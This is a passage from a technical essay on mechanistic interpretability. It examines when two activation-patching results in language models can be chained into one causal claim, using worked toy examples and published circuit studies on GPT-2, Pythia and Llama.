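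Reiss also raises an objection that a rule for choosing alternatives would not answer. An assassin who shoots someone makes a death happen earlier, and a doctor who treats a patient makes a death happen later. The four-place claims about the timing have exactly the same form, yet people say that the assassin caused a death and the doctor prevented one. Reiss attributes the difference to norms, since dying early is bad and dying late usually isn't. So two people can agree about both alternatives and about what would have happened, and still disagree about whether to use the word "cause".

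## The conditions under which two patching results chain

A patching experiment specifies the alternatives that an ordinary causal claim leaves unstated, so we can determine exactly whether two patching results chain. The answer depends on which values the two experiments compare at the site they share and on the state of the rest of the network.

No one seems to have published the conditions for joining two patching experiments in this way. But the conditions follow from definitions in causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the routes by which it reaches the outcome. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closest, but it analyses how an input affects the output through one component, rather than how two patches inside the network join.

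### Matching the middle value

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether site A affects the output score Y through a later site B. A has the value $a$ on the clean prompt, and $a^*$ is a replacement value. Let $B(a^*)$ be the value of B when the researcher sets A to $a^*$ and the rest of the clean run proceeds as usual. Let $Y(a, b)$ be the output score when A is $a$, B is $b$, and the rest of the clean run proceeds as usual. Without any patch, B has the value $b = B(a)$ and the score is $Y(a, b)$.

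The chain has two links:

1. Run the clean prompt with A set to $a^*$. Save the value that B takes, $b^* = B(a^*)$.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Leave A alone, set B to $b^*$, and record the score, $Y(a, b^*)$.

The second link inserts exactly the value that the first link produced, which is value matching. Its effect on the score is

$$Y(a, b^*) - Y(a, b) = Y(a, B(a^*)) - Y(a, B(a))$$

The right-hand side is A's indirect effect through B, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines it. A keeps its reference value, $a$, and B takes the value it would have had if A had changed.

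Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease. To find the drug's indirect effect through aspirin, we would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug. This is hard to do with people, because we can't find out how much aspirin that is without giving the patient the drug. The problem doesn't arise in a network, where a researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary and change only the patch.

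The second link inserts a value from a run that already contains a patch. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a formal theory for mechanistic interpretability, calls this a recursive interchange intervention.

The equation holds however the network computes Y, even when A has a bypass, a route to the output that doesn't go through B. In the second link, A keeps its clean value, so its effects through other routes are the same as in the clean run, and only the change in B can affect the score.

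The researcher has to match the values prompt by prompt. If the later layers are nonlinear, inserting the average of $b^*$ over many prompts can give a different result from inserting each prompt's own $b^*$ and averaging the scores.

### The same prompt with two middle contrasts

It may seem enough to use the same counterfactual prompt in both links. A small invented example shows why it isn't. Let B have two parts, $b_1$ and $b_2$, both equal to 1 in the clean run, and let the output score be

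$$Y = 0.2\,b_1 + 4\,b_2$$

The clean score is 4.2. The researcher patches A's value from the counterfactual prompt into the clean run. This sets $b_1$ to 0 and leaves $b_2$ at 1, so the score falls to 4.0.

However, when the researcher runs the counterfactual prompt in full, both parts of B are 0. If the second link uses B's value from that run, the score falls from 4.2 to 0.

| Experiment in the clean run | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Y | Fall in Y |
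|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 1 | 4.2 | |
| Patch A from the counterfactual prompt | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 (4.8%) |
| Patch B with the value that patching A produced | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 (4.8%) |
| Patch B from the full counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 (100%) |

A's effect through B is 0.2, but a researcher who joins the second and fourth rows would report that A changes B and that B accounts for the whole score, which makes A look essential. The second link overstates A's effect through B by a factor of 21. Both experiments used the same clean and counterfactual prompts, but the middle contrast was (1, 1) rather than (0, 1) in the first link and (1, 1) rather than (0, 0) in the second.

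The values differ because a full run on the counterfactual prompt changes everything upstream of B, including whatever sets $b_2$, while the first link changes only A. B's value from the full run is the right one to insert only if it equals $b^*$ or at least has the same effect on the later layers. That would hold if every difference between the prompts that reaches B passed through A.

Heimersheim and Nanda make a related point about denoising, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. The counterfactual prompts are random words. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to bring back "Prize", because that value was computed with all the earlier components clean. Restoring only the head's clean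 value isn't enough, because the word "Peace" is still missing. If we took the neuron's result as the second link in a chain from the head, we would wrongly expect restoring the head to bring back "Prize" too.

The result in the fourth row of the table is still correct about what happens when B takes the value (0, 0), but patching A never gives B that value.

### Bypasses and the total effect

A's total effect is the change in the score when the researcher patches A and lets the change spread through every route:

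$$\text{total effect} = Y(a^*, b^*) - Y(a, b)$$

An end-to-end test measures this directly. We can split it into two parts by adding and subtracting $Y(a, b^*)$:

$$\text{total effect} = \underbrace{Y(a, b^*) - Y(a, b)}_{\text{indirect effect through B}} + \underbrace{Y(a^*, b^*) - Y(a, b^*)}_{\text{contribution of the bypass}}$$

So a value-matched chain gives the total effect only when the last term is zero. Differential transitivity needs this further premise, which always holds if A has no bypass.

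In the two-part example the last term was zero. Now suppose that A also affects the score directly:

$$Y = 0.2\,b_1 + 4\,b_2 + 0.2\,(1 - a)$$

A is 1 in the clean run and 0 after the patch. As before, patching A sets $b_1$ to 0 and leaves $b_2$ at 1.

| A | B | Y | Change from clean | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 4.2 | | Clean score |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 4.0 | −0.2 | Indirect effect through B |
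| 0 | (1, 1) | 4.4 | +0.2 | Direct effect, with B held at its clean value |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 4.2 | 0 | Total effect |

The middle values match, and patching A still lowers the score by 0.2 through B. But the direct route raises the score by the same amount, so patching A leaves the output unchanged. The chain therefore supports the claim that A affects the output along the route through B, but not the claim that A affects the output overall. The boulder case has the same pattern.

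Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two arrangements that may produce results like these. In mediation, A affects the output through B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's signal as input and boosts it or cancels part of it. Patching whole components doesn't show which arrangement is present, but patching only the connection between A and B can.

The direct effect in the table is the same whether B has its clean or its altered value, because the terms of Y add. In general the two direct effects can differ, and the literature uses both. Pearl's natural direct effect holds the middle variable at its reference value, giving $Y(a^*, b) - Y(a, b)$. *Causal Abstraction* defines the direct effect with the middle variable at its new value, which is the last term of the equation above. Only this version always adds to the indirect effect to give the total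 effect. Pearl shows that his direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models.

Another of Pearl's examples shows how much the choice can matter. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. If we also assume that aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is zero. Pearl's direct effect is zero too, because the drug doesn't help without aspirin. Yet the drug cures the patient, because treated patients take both. In a network, A might similarly change B and also supply something that later layers need to use B's new value. A value-matched chain would then show no effect through B, even though patching A changes the output and would not do so if B stayed the same.

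### How common bypasses are

In a transformer, the earlier site in almost any pair can affect the output without going through the later one. Each head's output stays in the residual stream, so a head in layer 5 can influence the output both through a head in layer 9 and around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the input can likewise bypass any single patched head or MLP, because the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer carry information past it.

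A later backup head may make up for part of what B has lost. If it responds to the change in B, its response is part of B's effect, because the same compensation occurs in the second link. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the original contribution, so patching B would show only about 30% of what B normally adds. If the backup head responds to A by a route that doesn't include B, its response is part of the bypass, and the second link doesn't include it.

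A link into B may also be worth finding when nobody has yet connected that link to the output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Earlier researchers had looked for the features behind this prediction. A feature here is a pattern of activation that a separate network has learned to pick out. The researchers found a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a series, but they found nothing that fed into it because their method kept only features that affected the output score. Mueller instead used this feature's activation as the score and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

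These results explain how the layer-3 feature arises. To show that a number detector also affects the prediction of "4" through that feature, one would have to insert the value the feature takes when only the detector changes.

### Noising one link and denoising the other

So far both links have used the clean run. If one link is a noising experiment and the other a denoising experiment, the chain can fail even when the middle values match and there is no bypass.

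Let B copy A, and let the output be 1 only if B and a separate site, G, are both 1:

$$b = a \qquad Y = b \text{ AND } g$$

A doesn't influence G. All of the sites are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run.

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | $g$ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noising B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
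| Denoising A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose noising A breaks the behaviour completely through its effect on B. A researcher noises A and finds that B changes, then denoises B and finds that the output stays at 0. Joining these two results wrongly suggests that A has no effect on the output through B.

The opposite combination gives the opposite error. Denoising A changes B from 0 to 1, and noising B changes the output from 1 to 0. Chaining these results would lead us to expect restoring A in the counterfactual run to restore the output, but it doesn't, because G is still 0.

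All four patching experiments compare the same two values of B, 0 and 1, but the value of G differs between them. A chain therefore needs a common background as well as a common middle contrast. In the example, chaining two experiments of the same type, either noising or denoising, gives the correct result for that type.

The gap between the two directions has a simple formula. Let $b$ and $g$ be the clean values and $b'$ and $g'$ the counterfactual ones. Writing Y as a function of these two sites, the effect of B in the clean background minus its effect in the counterfactual background is

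$$[Y(b, g) - Y(b', g)] - [Y(b, g') - Y(b', g')]$$

In the AND example this is $(1 - 0) - (0 - 0) = 1$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this quantity the interaction between a component and its bypass, which for them means everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component. They prove that for smooth networks it equals

$$\delta_B^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_R$$

Here $\delta_B$ is the change in B's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_R$ is the change in the rest of the residual stream at that point. $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, averaged over the region that the two changes span. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes on the score add. In those cases, noising and denoising results for B are interchangeable, as long as they compare the same two values. The first link needs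 a similar check, because noising A and denoising A can move B between different pairs of values when B also depends on other sites.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for every head in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, using 1,000 prompt pairs whose counterfactual prompts contain three unrelated names. For head 9.9, a name mover, denoising changed the logit difference by about 2.58 and noising by about 0.29. So a chain that ends in this head would look almost nine times as strong with a denoising link as with a noising link.

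The pattern was reversed for the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help other heads detect it. All nine ranked among the 26 most important of the model's 144 heads under noising, but only one did under denoising. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed also has 26 heads, so a study that relied on denoising alone could have missed most of this group.

The size of the problem depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by noising and by denoising, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which one word changes between singular and plural, and 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names. With three unrelated names it fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. These figures compare rankings over all heads, so a high correlation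 doesn't guarantee that the interaction is small at the head where two links meet.

Researchers test methods for finding circuits on models made with Tracr, a tool that turns simple programs into working transformers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models. A method that mixes noising and denoising links could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

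The names of these quantities also cause confusion. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Under Pearl's definition, either could be the natural indirect effect, depending on which run supplies the reference value.

### Multiplying two scores

Researchers often report normalised scores, so it is tempting to multiply them. Suppose that patching A produces half of the change in B, and that patching B removes all of the gap between the clean and counterfactual outputs. It seems to follow that A accounts for half of the gap. (The share that a noising patch removes is 1 minus the normalised score.)

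In the two-part example without the direct term, patching A changes one of B's two parts, which we might count as half of the change. Patching B from the full counterfactual run removes 100% of the gap. The product is 50%, but A's actual effect through B is 4.8%. If we measured B's change by distance instead, patching A would move B by about 71% of the distance from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the product would be 71%.

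The product depends on how we turn B's change into a single number. Counting parts or measuring distance gives $b_1$ and $b_2$ equal weight, but their weights in the output are 0.2 and 4. If the first score used these weights, it would be 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8%, and the product would be correct. In a real network the weights are usually unknown, and inserting $b^*$ is a more direct way to get the answer.

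If the score is nonlinear in B, multiplying the two patching results can give the wrong answer even when B is a single number. Let the score be $Y = b^2$, where $b$ is the value of B, equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. Suppose patching A lowers B to 0.5, which is 50% of the full change in B. Patching B from the counterfactual run lowers the score by 100%. The product of these results is 50%, but setting B to 0.5 lowers the score from 1 to 0.25, a fall of 75%.

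Multiplication works when B is a single number and the score depends on it linearly. Let each unit of B contribute $k$ to the score. Let $b'$ be B's value in the full counterfactual run, and let $y$ and $y'$ be the clean and counterfactual scores. Then

$$\frac{b - b^*}{b - b'} \times \frac{k\,(b - b')}{y - y'} = \frac{k\,(b - b^*)}{y - y'}$$

The counterfactual change in B cancels, which leaves A's indirect effect as a share of the output gap. This requires both links to measure B against the same $b'$. If B is a vector, the same calculation works when patching A moves B part of the way along the straight line from $b$ to $b'$ and the score changes linearly along that line. It also works if the output is linear in B and the first link measures B using the output's weights.

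This condition is different from the one for mixing noising and denoising. If $Y = b^2 + g$, there is no interaction between B and G, so the direction of patching doesn't change B's effect. But multiplying the scores still gives the wrong answer, because $Y$ is not linear in $b$.

How close a trained network is to linear depends on the site. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the logit difference as a mostly linear function of the residual stream, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The linear approximation is therefore most plausible for a late head that writes directly to the logits. There is less reason to expect it to hold when B is an earlier head whose output changes where later heads attend.

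Adding the scores of sites along a chain is also unsafe. If A works only through B, patching both sites has the same effect as patching B alone, because the patch to B overwrites whatever A did. The sum of their separate effects counts A's contribution twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found results of this kind in GPT-2 small for heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name and the earlier heads that supply those heads with information. In all 36 pairs, the effect of patching both heads was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

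### Halpern's conditions

The equations above give the size of an effect, while Halpern's 2016 conditions concern only whether the output depends on A at all. They apply in a fixed causal setting, which for a network means the trained model and one prompt. They assume two "but-for" links, meaning that B would have been different but for A's actual value, and Y would have been different but for B's actual value.

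In his first set of conditions, Y depends on A if there are alternative values $a^*$, $b^*$ and $y^*$ such that:

- setting A to $a^*$ gives B the value $b^*$;
- setting A to $a^*$ and B to $b^*$ together gives Y the value $y^*$;
- $y^*$ differs from the actual value of Y.

Since $a^*$ already gives B the value $b^*$, also setting B to $b^*$ changes nothing. The second condition therefore describes the same run as patching A alone and measuring the output, so checking these conditions still requires an end-to-end test. The usual second link can replace that test only when the bypass contributes nothing.

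Mueller summarizes these conditions as plain entailments, such as "$A = a_1$ entails $B = b_1$", and omits the fixed setting included in the original. These differences affect Mueller's argument that the conditions are unlikely to hold in a network because many other neurons influence B, so A alone will rarely determine its value. Once we fix the prompt, the other neurons have definite values too, and each value of A leads to exactly one value of B. Their influence on B therefore doesn't prevent the first condition from holding.

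The summary also leaves out the requirement that both links be "but for" links. Its explanation refers to the disjunction of A and B, but its formula joins them with "and", as Halpern's condition does.

Even with these corrections, chains in neural networks require caution, because the output might stay the same after A changes, as when a bypass cancels the effect through B. The conditions are also too easy to meet when Y is a continuous score. Almost any patch will change a logit difference by some tiny amount, and then Y depends on A in Halpern's sense. Researchers usually need to know the size of the effect.

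Halpern's second set is stricter. It again assumes the two links, and adds that:

- for every value B can take, some value of A produces it;
- B lies on every causal path from A to Y.

Because Y depends on B, some alternative value of B changes Y. By the first requirement, some value of A gives B that alternative value. By the second requirement, A can affect Y only through B, so setting A to that value of A changes Y in the same way.

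A single head is unlikely to meet the first requirement. If B is a vector with many components and other heads also contribute to it, no change to A will produce every possible value of B. However, the proof uses only one value of B, the one that changes the output. A value-matched second link inserts a value that A produced. If that value changes the output, the first requirement isn't needed, but B must still lie on every path.

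### Why a bottleneck helps

Mueller suggests that a chain would be transitive if B were a bottleneck through which everything from A had to pass, and gives the whole residual stream as an example. Suppose A is a head in layer 5 and B is the residual stream after layer 8, at all token positions. The later layers receive only this stream. If the researcher patches A, saves the whole stream after layer 8, and inserts it into a new clean run, the later layers produce the same output as they did when A was patched. The indirect effect through B therefore equals the total effect, however nonlinear the later layers are.

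The stream at one token position may not carry all of A's effect. If A's output is at an earlier token, later heads at the last token can read the change from that earlier position. If A's output is at the last token of the prompt, the change can't spread to any other position, because tokens can't attend to later positions, so the stream at the last token is a complete bottleneck.

Value matching is still necessary. The residual stream from a full run on the counterfactual prompt contains every difference between the prompts, so inserting it at all positions produces the counterfactual output. A would then appear to cause the whole gap, even if it contributes very little.

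A bottleneck of this size makes the chain reliable but not very informative. Any effect that a layer-5 head has on the output must pass through the residual stream after layer 8, so we learn nothing about how the model works by confirming that it does. Mueller notes that such coarse units are generally hard to interpret, and sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons, heads or features.

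B can also be a group of sites. If a few heads together carry A's total effect on the score, inserting all their matched values at once will reproduce it. If they carry only part of it, the shortfall is the contribution of the remaining routes. The researcher should save the matched values from a single run with A patched, because changes in earlier members of the group may affect later ones.

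## When the links use different counterfactual inputs

Two links can compare different values of the middle site even when they share a counterfactual prompt, because patching one site changes less of the network than running the whole prompt does. When the links use different counterfactual prompts, they may not even concern the same information.

Patching from a counterfactual prompt reveals only the computation that differs between it and the clean prompt. So when a patch has no effect, the model may not use the site, or the site's value may not differ between the two prompts. The effect score alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing the site's values on the two prompts would help.

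Researchers also use this property deliberately. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads behind particular steps of a deduction, such as choosing a premise. The prompts in each pair must differ precisely at the step being studied, so the corrupted prompts change, for example, the value of a fact or the definition of a rule. This is a sensible way to find the heads for one step, but a chain through several steps would use a different contrast for each link.

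### Three changes to the Mary and John prompt

The clean prompt is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". Here are three possible counterfactual prompts:

- Role swap: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This changes which name is repeated.
- Order swap: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This reverses the first two names.
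- Third name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The giver is someone new.

| | Clean | Role swap | Order swap | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | John | Mary | John | Anna |
| Right answer | Mary | John | Mary | Mary or John |
| Answer's place among the first two names | First | Second | Second | Either |
| Repeated name | John | Mary | John | None |
| First clause | | Same as clean | Changed | Same as clean |

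The role swap changes the answer and its position together, so it can't show which of the two a site encodes. It leaves the first clause unchanged, and one of the two names still appears twice. A head that only detects that some name is repeated has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has no effect.

The order swap changes the answer's position but keeps the answer, the giver and the repeated name. Since "Mary" is right in both prompts, the logit difference is about the same in both runs, so the normalised score would divide by a number close to zero. A researcher might therefore use the order swap for the link from A to B, where the measure is the change in B, and another prompt for the link from B to the output.

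Using a third name for the giver removes the repetition, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of repetition because the giver's name changes too. "Mary" and "John" are then equally good answers, so we expect an average logit difference near zero, roughly halfway between the clean and role-swap runs. Wang and colleagues' version, which uses three unrelated names, also changes the names in the first clause.

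Suppose a researcher finds that patching A changes B with the order swap, and that patching B changes the output with the role swap. At least two different networks would give these results.

Network 1 is the false chain described earlier. A changes only the information B's output carries about the name's place, and the later layers ignore it.

In network 2, A's output determines which place B copies from. Patching A with its order-swap value makes B copy from the second place. But the rest of the run still uses the clean prompt, where the second name is "John", so the model favours "John", although "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts.

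| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's output on the clean prompt | Mary, first | Mary |
| B's output after patching A from the order swap | Mary, second | John |
| Model's answer after that patch | Mary | John |
| B's output on the role-swap prompt | John, second | John |
| Model's answer after patching B from the role swap | John | John |

Both links hold in both networks, but A affects the answer through B only in network 2. We therefore can't join the link found with the order swap to the link found with the role swap without further evidence, such as a value-matched second link.

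Using the order swap for both links wouldn't solve the problem. In network 2, B's output on the full order-swap prompt is "Mary", the same as on the clean prompt. Inserting it would change nothing, so the researcher would reject a chain that works.

Joining a third-name link to a role-swap link can misstate the size of an effect. Suppose A detects the repetition and, when A takes its third-name value, B's output becomes an even mixture of the two names. The role swap instead replaces "Mary" with "John" entirely in B's output. If the score is linear in B's output, the role-swap link makes A's effect through B look twice as large as it is.

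### Swapping the letter or the answer

Multiple-choice questions have a similar structure, since the right option has a place in the list, a text and a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* tests Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on questions with four options. Suppose the clean prompt lists "(A) white" and then "(B) grey", and "white" is correct. A letter swap gives "(B) white" and then "(A) grey". A content swap gives "(A) grey" and then "(B) white". Both change the right letter from A to B, but only the content swap changes the right option's place in the list.

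The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. It reassigned the letters at random and tested the probes again without retraining them. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes could identify the place of the correct option but not its letter. In the later layers, close to the point where the model answers, they could identify the letter. This suggests that the model first selects an option and then finds its letter. A letter swap doesn't change the selected place, so it can't reveal a site that encodes only this place. A researcher might therefore use a content swap to find the selection step and a letter swap to find the lettering step, and so join two links with different contrasts.

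The study patches the residual stream at particular token positions rather than individual heads or MLPs, so it doesn't provide a separate list of components for each swap. But it measures how the same positions respond to both swaps. In one experiment, the researchers took activations from the line break after an option in the clean prompt and inserted them after an option in the counterfactual prompt, matching the options either by text or by letter. They replaced either the whole vector or only its component along the direction that a probe uses to tell whether an option is correct. The normalised score here uses only the logit of the clean answer, without a foil.

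| Part replaced, and how options match | Llama, letter swap | Llama, content swap | Qwen, letter swap | Qwen, content swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole vector, same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Probe direction, same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction, same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

With whole vectors matched by letter, Llama's score is 0.94 for the letter swap but only 0.18 for the content swap. The study suggests that overwriting the whole vector in the content swap creates a mismatch with the surrounding text. Qwen instead scores higher for the content swap. The study also says that matching by text works better than matching by letter when the content moves, but its figures support this only for Llama.

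The probe direction gives more consistent results. Matching by letter works for both swaps in both models, and matching by text has little effect on the score or makes it worse. A chain through this direction would probably be less sensitive to the choice of swap than a chain through the whole vector. Still, the two swaps could give similar scores without comparing the same values.

### A circuit whose stages come from two contrasts

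In 2025, Yang and colleagues published a circuit built this way. The model sees examples of three-word patterns that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB, and then has to complete a new one. The words are arbitrary, so the model has to infer the rule. They proposed that the model completes the pattern in three stages: abstraction heads turn the words into variables, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads fetch the word for that variable.

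Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, follows their method in three smaller models. It uses one kind of prompt pair to find the abstraction and induction heads, and another to find the retrieval heads:

- The rule differs and the answer stays the same. For example, "sun box" continues with "sun" under ABA, and "box sun" continues with "sun" under ABB. This contrast finds the abstraction and induction heads.
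- The rule stays the same and the answer differs. This contrast finds the retrieval heads.

The rule contrast works like the order swap in network 2. If a patch carries the ABB rule into the prompt ending in "sun box", the model should answer "box", although "sun" is the right answer to both original prompts. Patching with the answer contrast can't identify a head that encodes only the rule, because the rule is the same in both prompts. So the separate results don't establish that the change the induction heads cause in the retrieval heads is the one that affects the answer.

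Wessel also tested the stages together in Gemma 2-2B by taking the outputs of seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads from prompts with ten examples and inserting them into prompts with none. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. The model answered the same prompt differently depending on which rule the examples had followed. Patching only the retrieval heads raised ABA accuracy to 18%, so their outputs alone don't explain the full result.

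Another experiment comes closer to testing the link between the stages. For each rule, Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 heads into a vector and injected a scaled version into the residual stream at layer 12. On prompts without examples, accuracy rose to 86% for ABA and 89% for ABB. When Wessel also zeroed the retrieval heads' outputs, accuracy fell to 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB.

This is good evidence that the injected rule information can't affect the answer without the retrieval heads. But zeroing these heads adds another contrast, because it removes everything they normally contribute, including anything they would contribute under either rule. It doesn't show that the change the vector causes in their outputs is enough to change the answer.

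The induction heads may also carry information beyond the rule. In prompts with one example, Wessel replaced their outputs with outputs from prompts that followed the same rule but shared no words with the target prompt. For ABA, this worked as well as using matching words in Llama 3.1-8B, with 83% accuracy either way. It had only 69% of the effect of matching words in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. In those two models, the middle value seems to contain information about both the rule and the words, and the two kinds of prompt pair change this information differently.

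Wessel notes that contrasting two rules finds only the heads that distinguish between them, and may miss early heads that support both. Patching all three stages into prompts with one example raised Gemma's ABA accuracy from 17% to 88%, compared with 99% when the prompt contained ten examples. Wessel thinks the missing heads probably explain the gap between 88% and 99%, but did not test this directly.

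### Zero, mean, noise and resampling

Researchers often say that they "ablated" a site, meaning that they removed its contribution. In practice they replace its value with another one, so an ablation is also a contrast. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the main methods:

- Zero ablation compares the clean value with zero. There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.
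- Mean ablation compares the clean value with an average over a reference set of prompts. This keeps what those prompts have in common, and the result depends on which prompts are in the set.
- Resampling ablation compares the clean value with the site's value on another prompt. If this is the paired counterfactual prompt, the method is ordinary noising. If it is a random prompt, the contrast changes with each draw.
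- Gaussian noising adds random noise to the vectors for the input tokens. It compares the clean value with whatever value the site takes when the model processes the damaged input, which depends on the amount of noise and on the particular draw.

To see how much these contrasts can differ, suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 4 when the answer is "Mary" and 2 when it is "John". Each unit of output adds 1 to the logit difference for "Mary" over "John", and the reference set contains equal numbers of "Mary" and "John" prompts.

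| Replacement | New value | Change when the answer is Mary | Change when the answer is John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired resampling | 2 or 4 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Mean ablation weakens the right answer half as much as paired resampling does. Zero ablation weakens the right answer when it is "Mary" and strengthens it when it is "John". Zero ablation mostly removes the 3 units that the head adds on average, which do not help distinguish the two answers.

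Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a single scale. Let $a$ be the site's value on the clean prompt, $a'$ its value on the paired counterfactual prompt, and $v$ the replacement. They define the dose as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

The dose is 1 at the clean value, −1 at the counterfactual value, and 0 halfway between them. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0. Zero ablation has a dose of −3 for the "Mary" prompt, which is beyond the counterfactual value, and +3 for the "John" prompt, which is beyond the clean value.

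With real data, the dose of a zero or mean ablation varies from pair to pair. If a pair's two values are close, the denominator is small and the dose can be very large. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the data, rather than the researcher, determines the dose. The scale works because they patch one number at a time. When a whole vector is patched, the replacement may not lie on the line between the clean and counterfactual values, and in that case no single number describes the contrast.

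One study tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one attribute. It varied the dose at one or two important neurons or, more generally, directions in the model's activations, and measured the contribution of later directions to the right answer. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later directions varied reliably with the dose, and the relationship was approximately linear between the counterfactual and clean values. The response levelled off beyond the counterfactual value, so the linear relationship didn't hold for the extreme doses that zero ablation can produce.

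Changes of sign matter most for chaining. In the clean run, one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B-it had a negative contribution to the right answer. As the researchers moved two earlier neurons further from their clean values, this contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9. A researcher who measured the link from this neuron to the output after a large change to the earlier neurons would therefore find the opposite sign. This evidence comes mainly from one task, though the researchers also checked the circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small.

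Earlier work has found that the choice of replacement matters. Zhang and Nanda compared random noise with name swaps in 2023. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in *Transformer circuit evaluation metrics are not robust* (2024) that scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour depend on the ablation method.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the circuit can change with the choice of replacement values. They used gradients to estimate patching effects in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and looked for the circuit that completes a date range with a later year. The circuit had 28 connections with mean ablation and 16 with paired counterfactual values, with all other settings the same. The overlap they report implies that all 16 were among the 28, so the other 12 appeared only with mean ablation. The two circuits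 still disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

On a grammar task, mean ablation gave a circuit with 24 connections, and paired counterfactual values gave the same 24 plus one more. But both circuits failed to match the model's output on about three-quarters of prompts, so their similarity is weak evidence.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in a counterfactual input, using nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The circuit changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits from repeated runs varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Two links that both use noise can therefore have different contrasts if their amplitudes differ.

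### Changing the inputs but keeping the kind of contrast

Researchers can also change the clean prompts while keeping the same kind of contrast. Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target.

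They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often the words occur in the models' training data, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They used three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and extracted 75 circuits in total. In every condition, they made the counterfactual prompt by replacing the repeated words with random words from the same band. The vocabulary changed between conditions, but the contrast was always between a prompt with the repetition and one without it.

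In Pythia-410m, two circuits from the same band shared on average 44.6% of the connections that appeared in either one, compared with 43.0% for circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and much of the variation occurred within bands. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 87 to 93% occurred in just one of the three extractions.

Makou and colleagues tested whether these connections were specialised by adding them to the connections that all five conditions shared. The average gain in accuracy on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the original band. They also transferred the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time.

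These results show that different circuit diagrams can represent the same computation, and that internal values can still work in another prompt when the vocabulary changes. They don't show that links survive a change in the kind of contrast, because the experiment didn't vary the kind of contrast. They also don't test whether a link from A to B in one band joins a link from B to the output in another. The transfers involved whole circuits, groups of connections or the full residual stream, rather than the value of one middle site.

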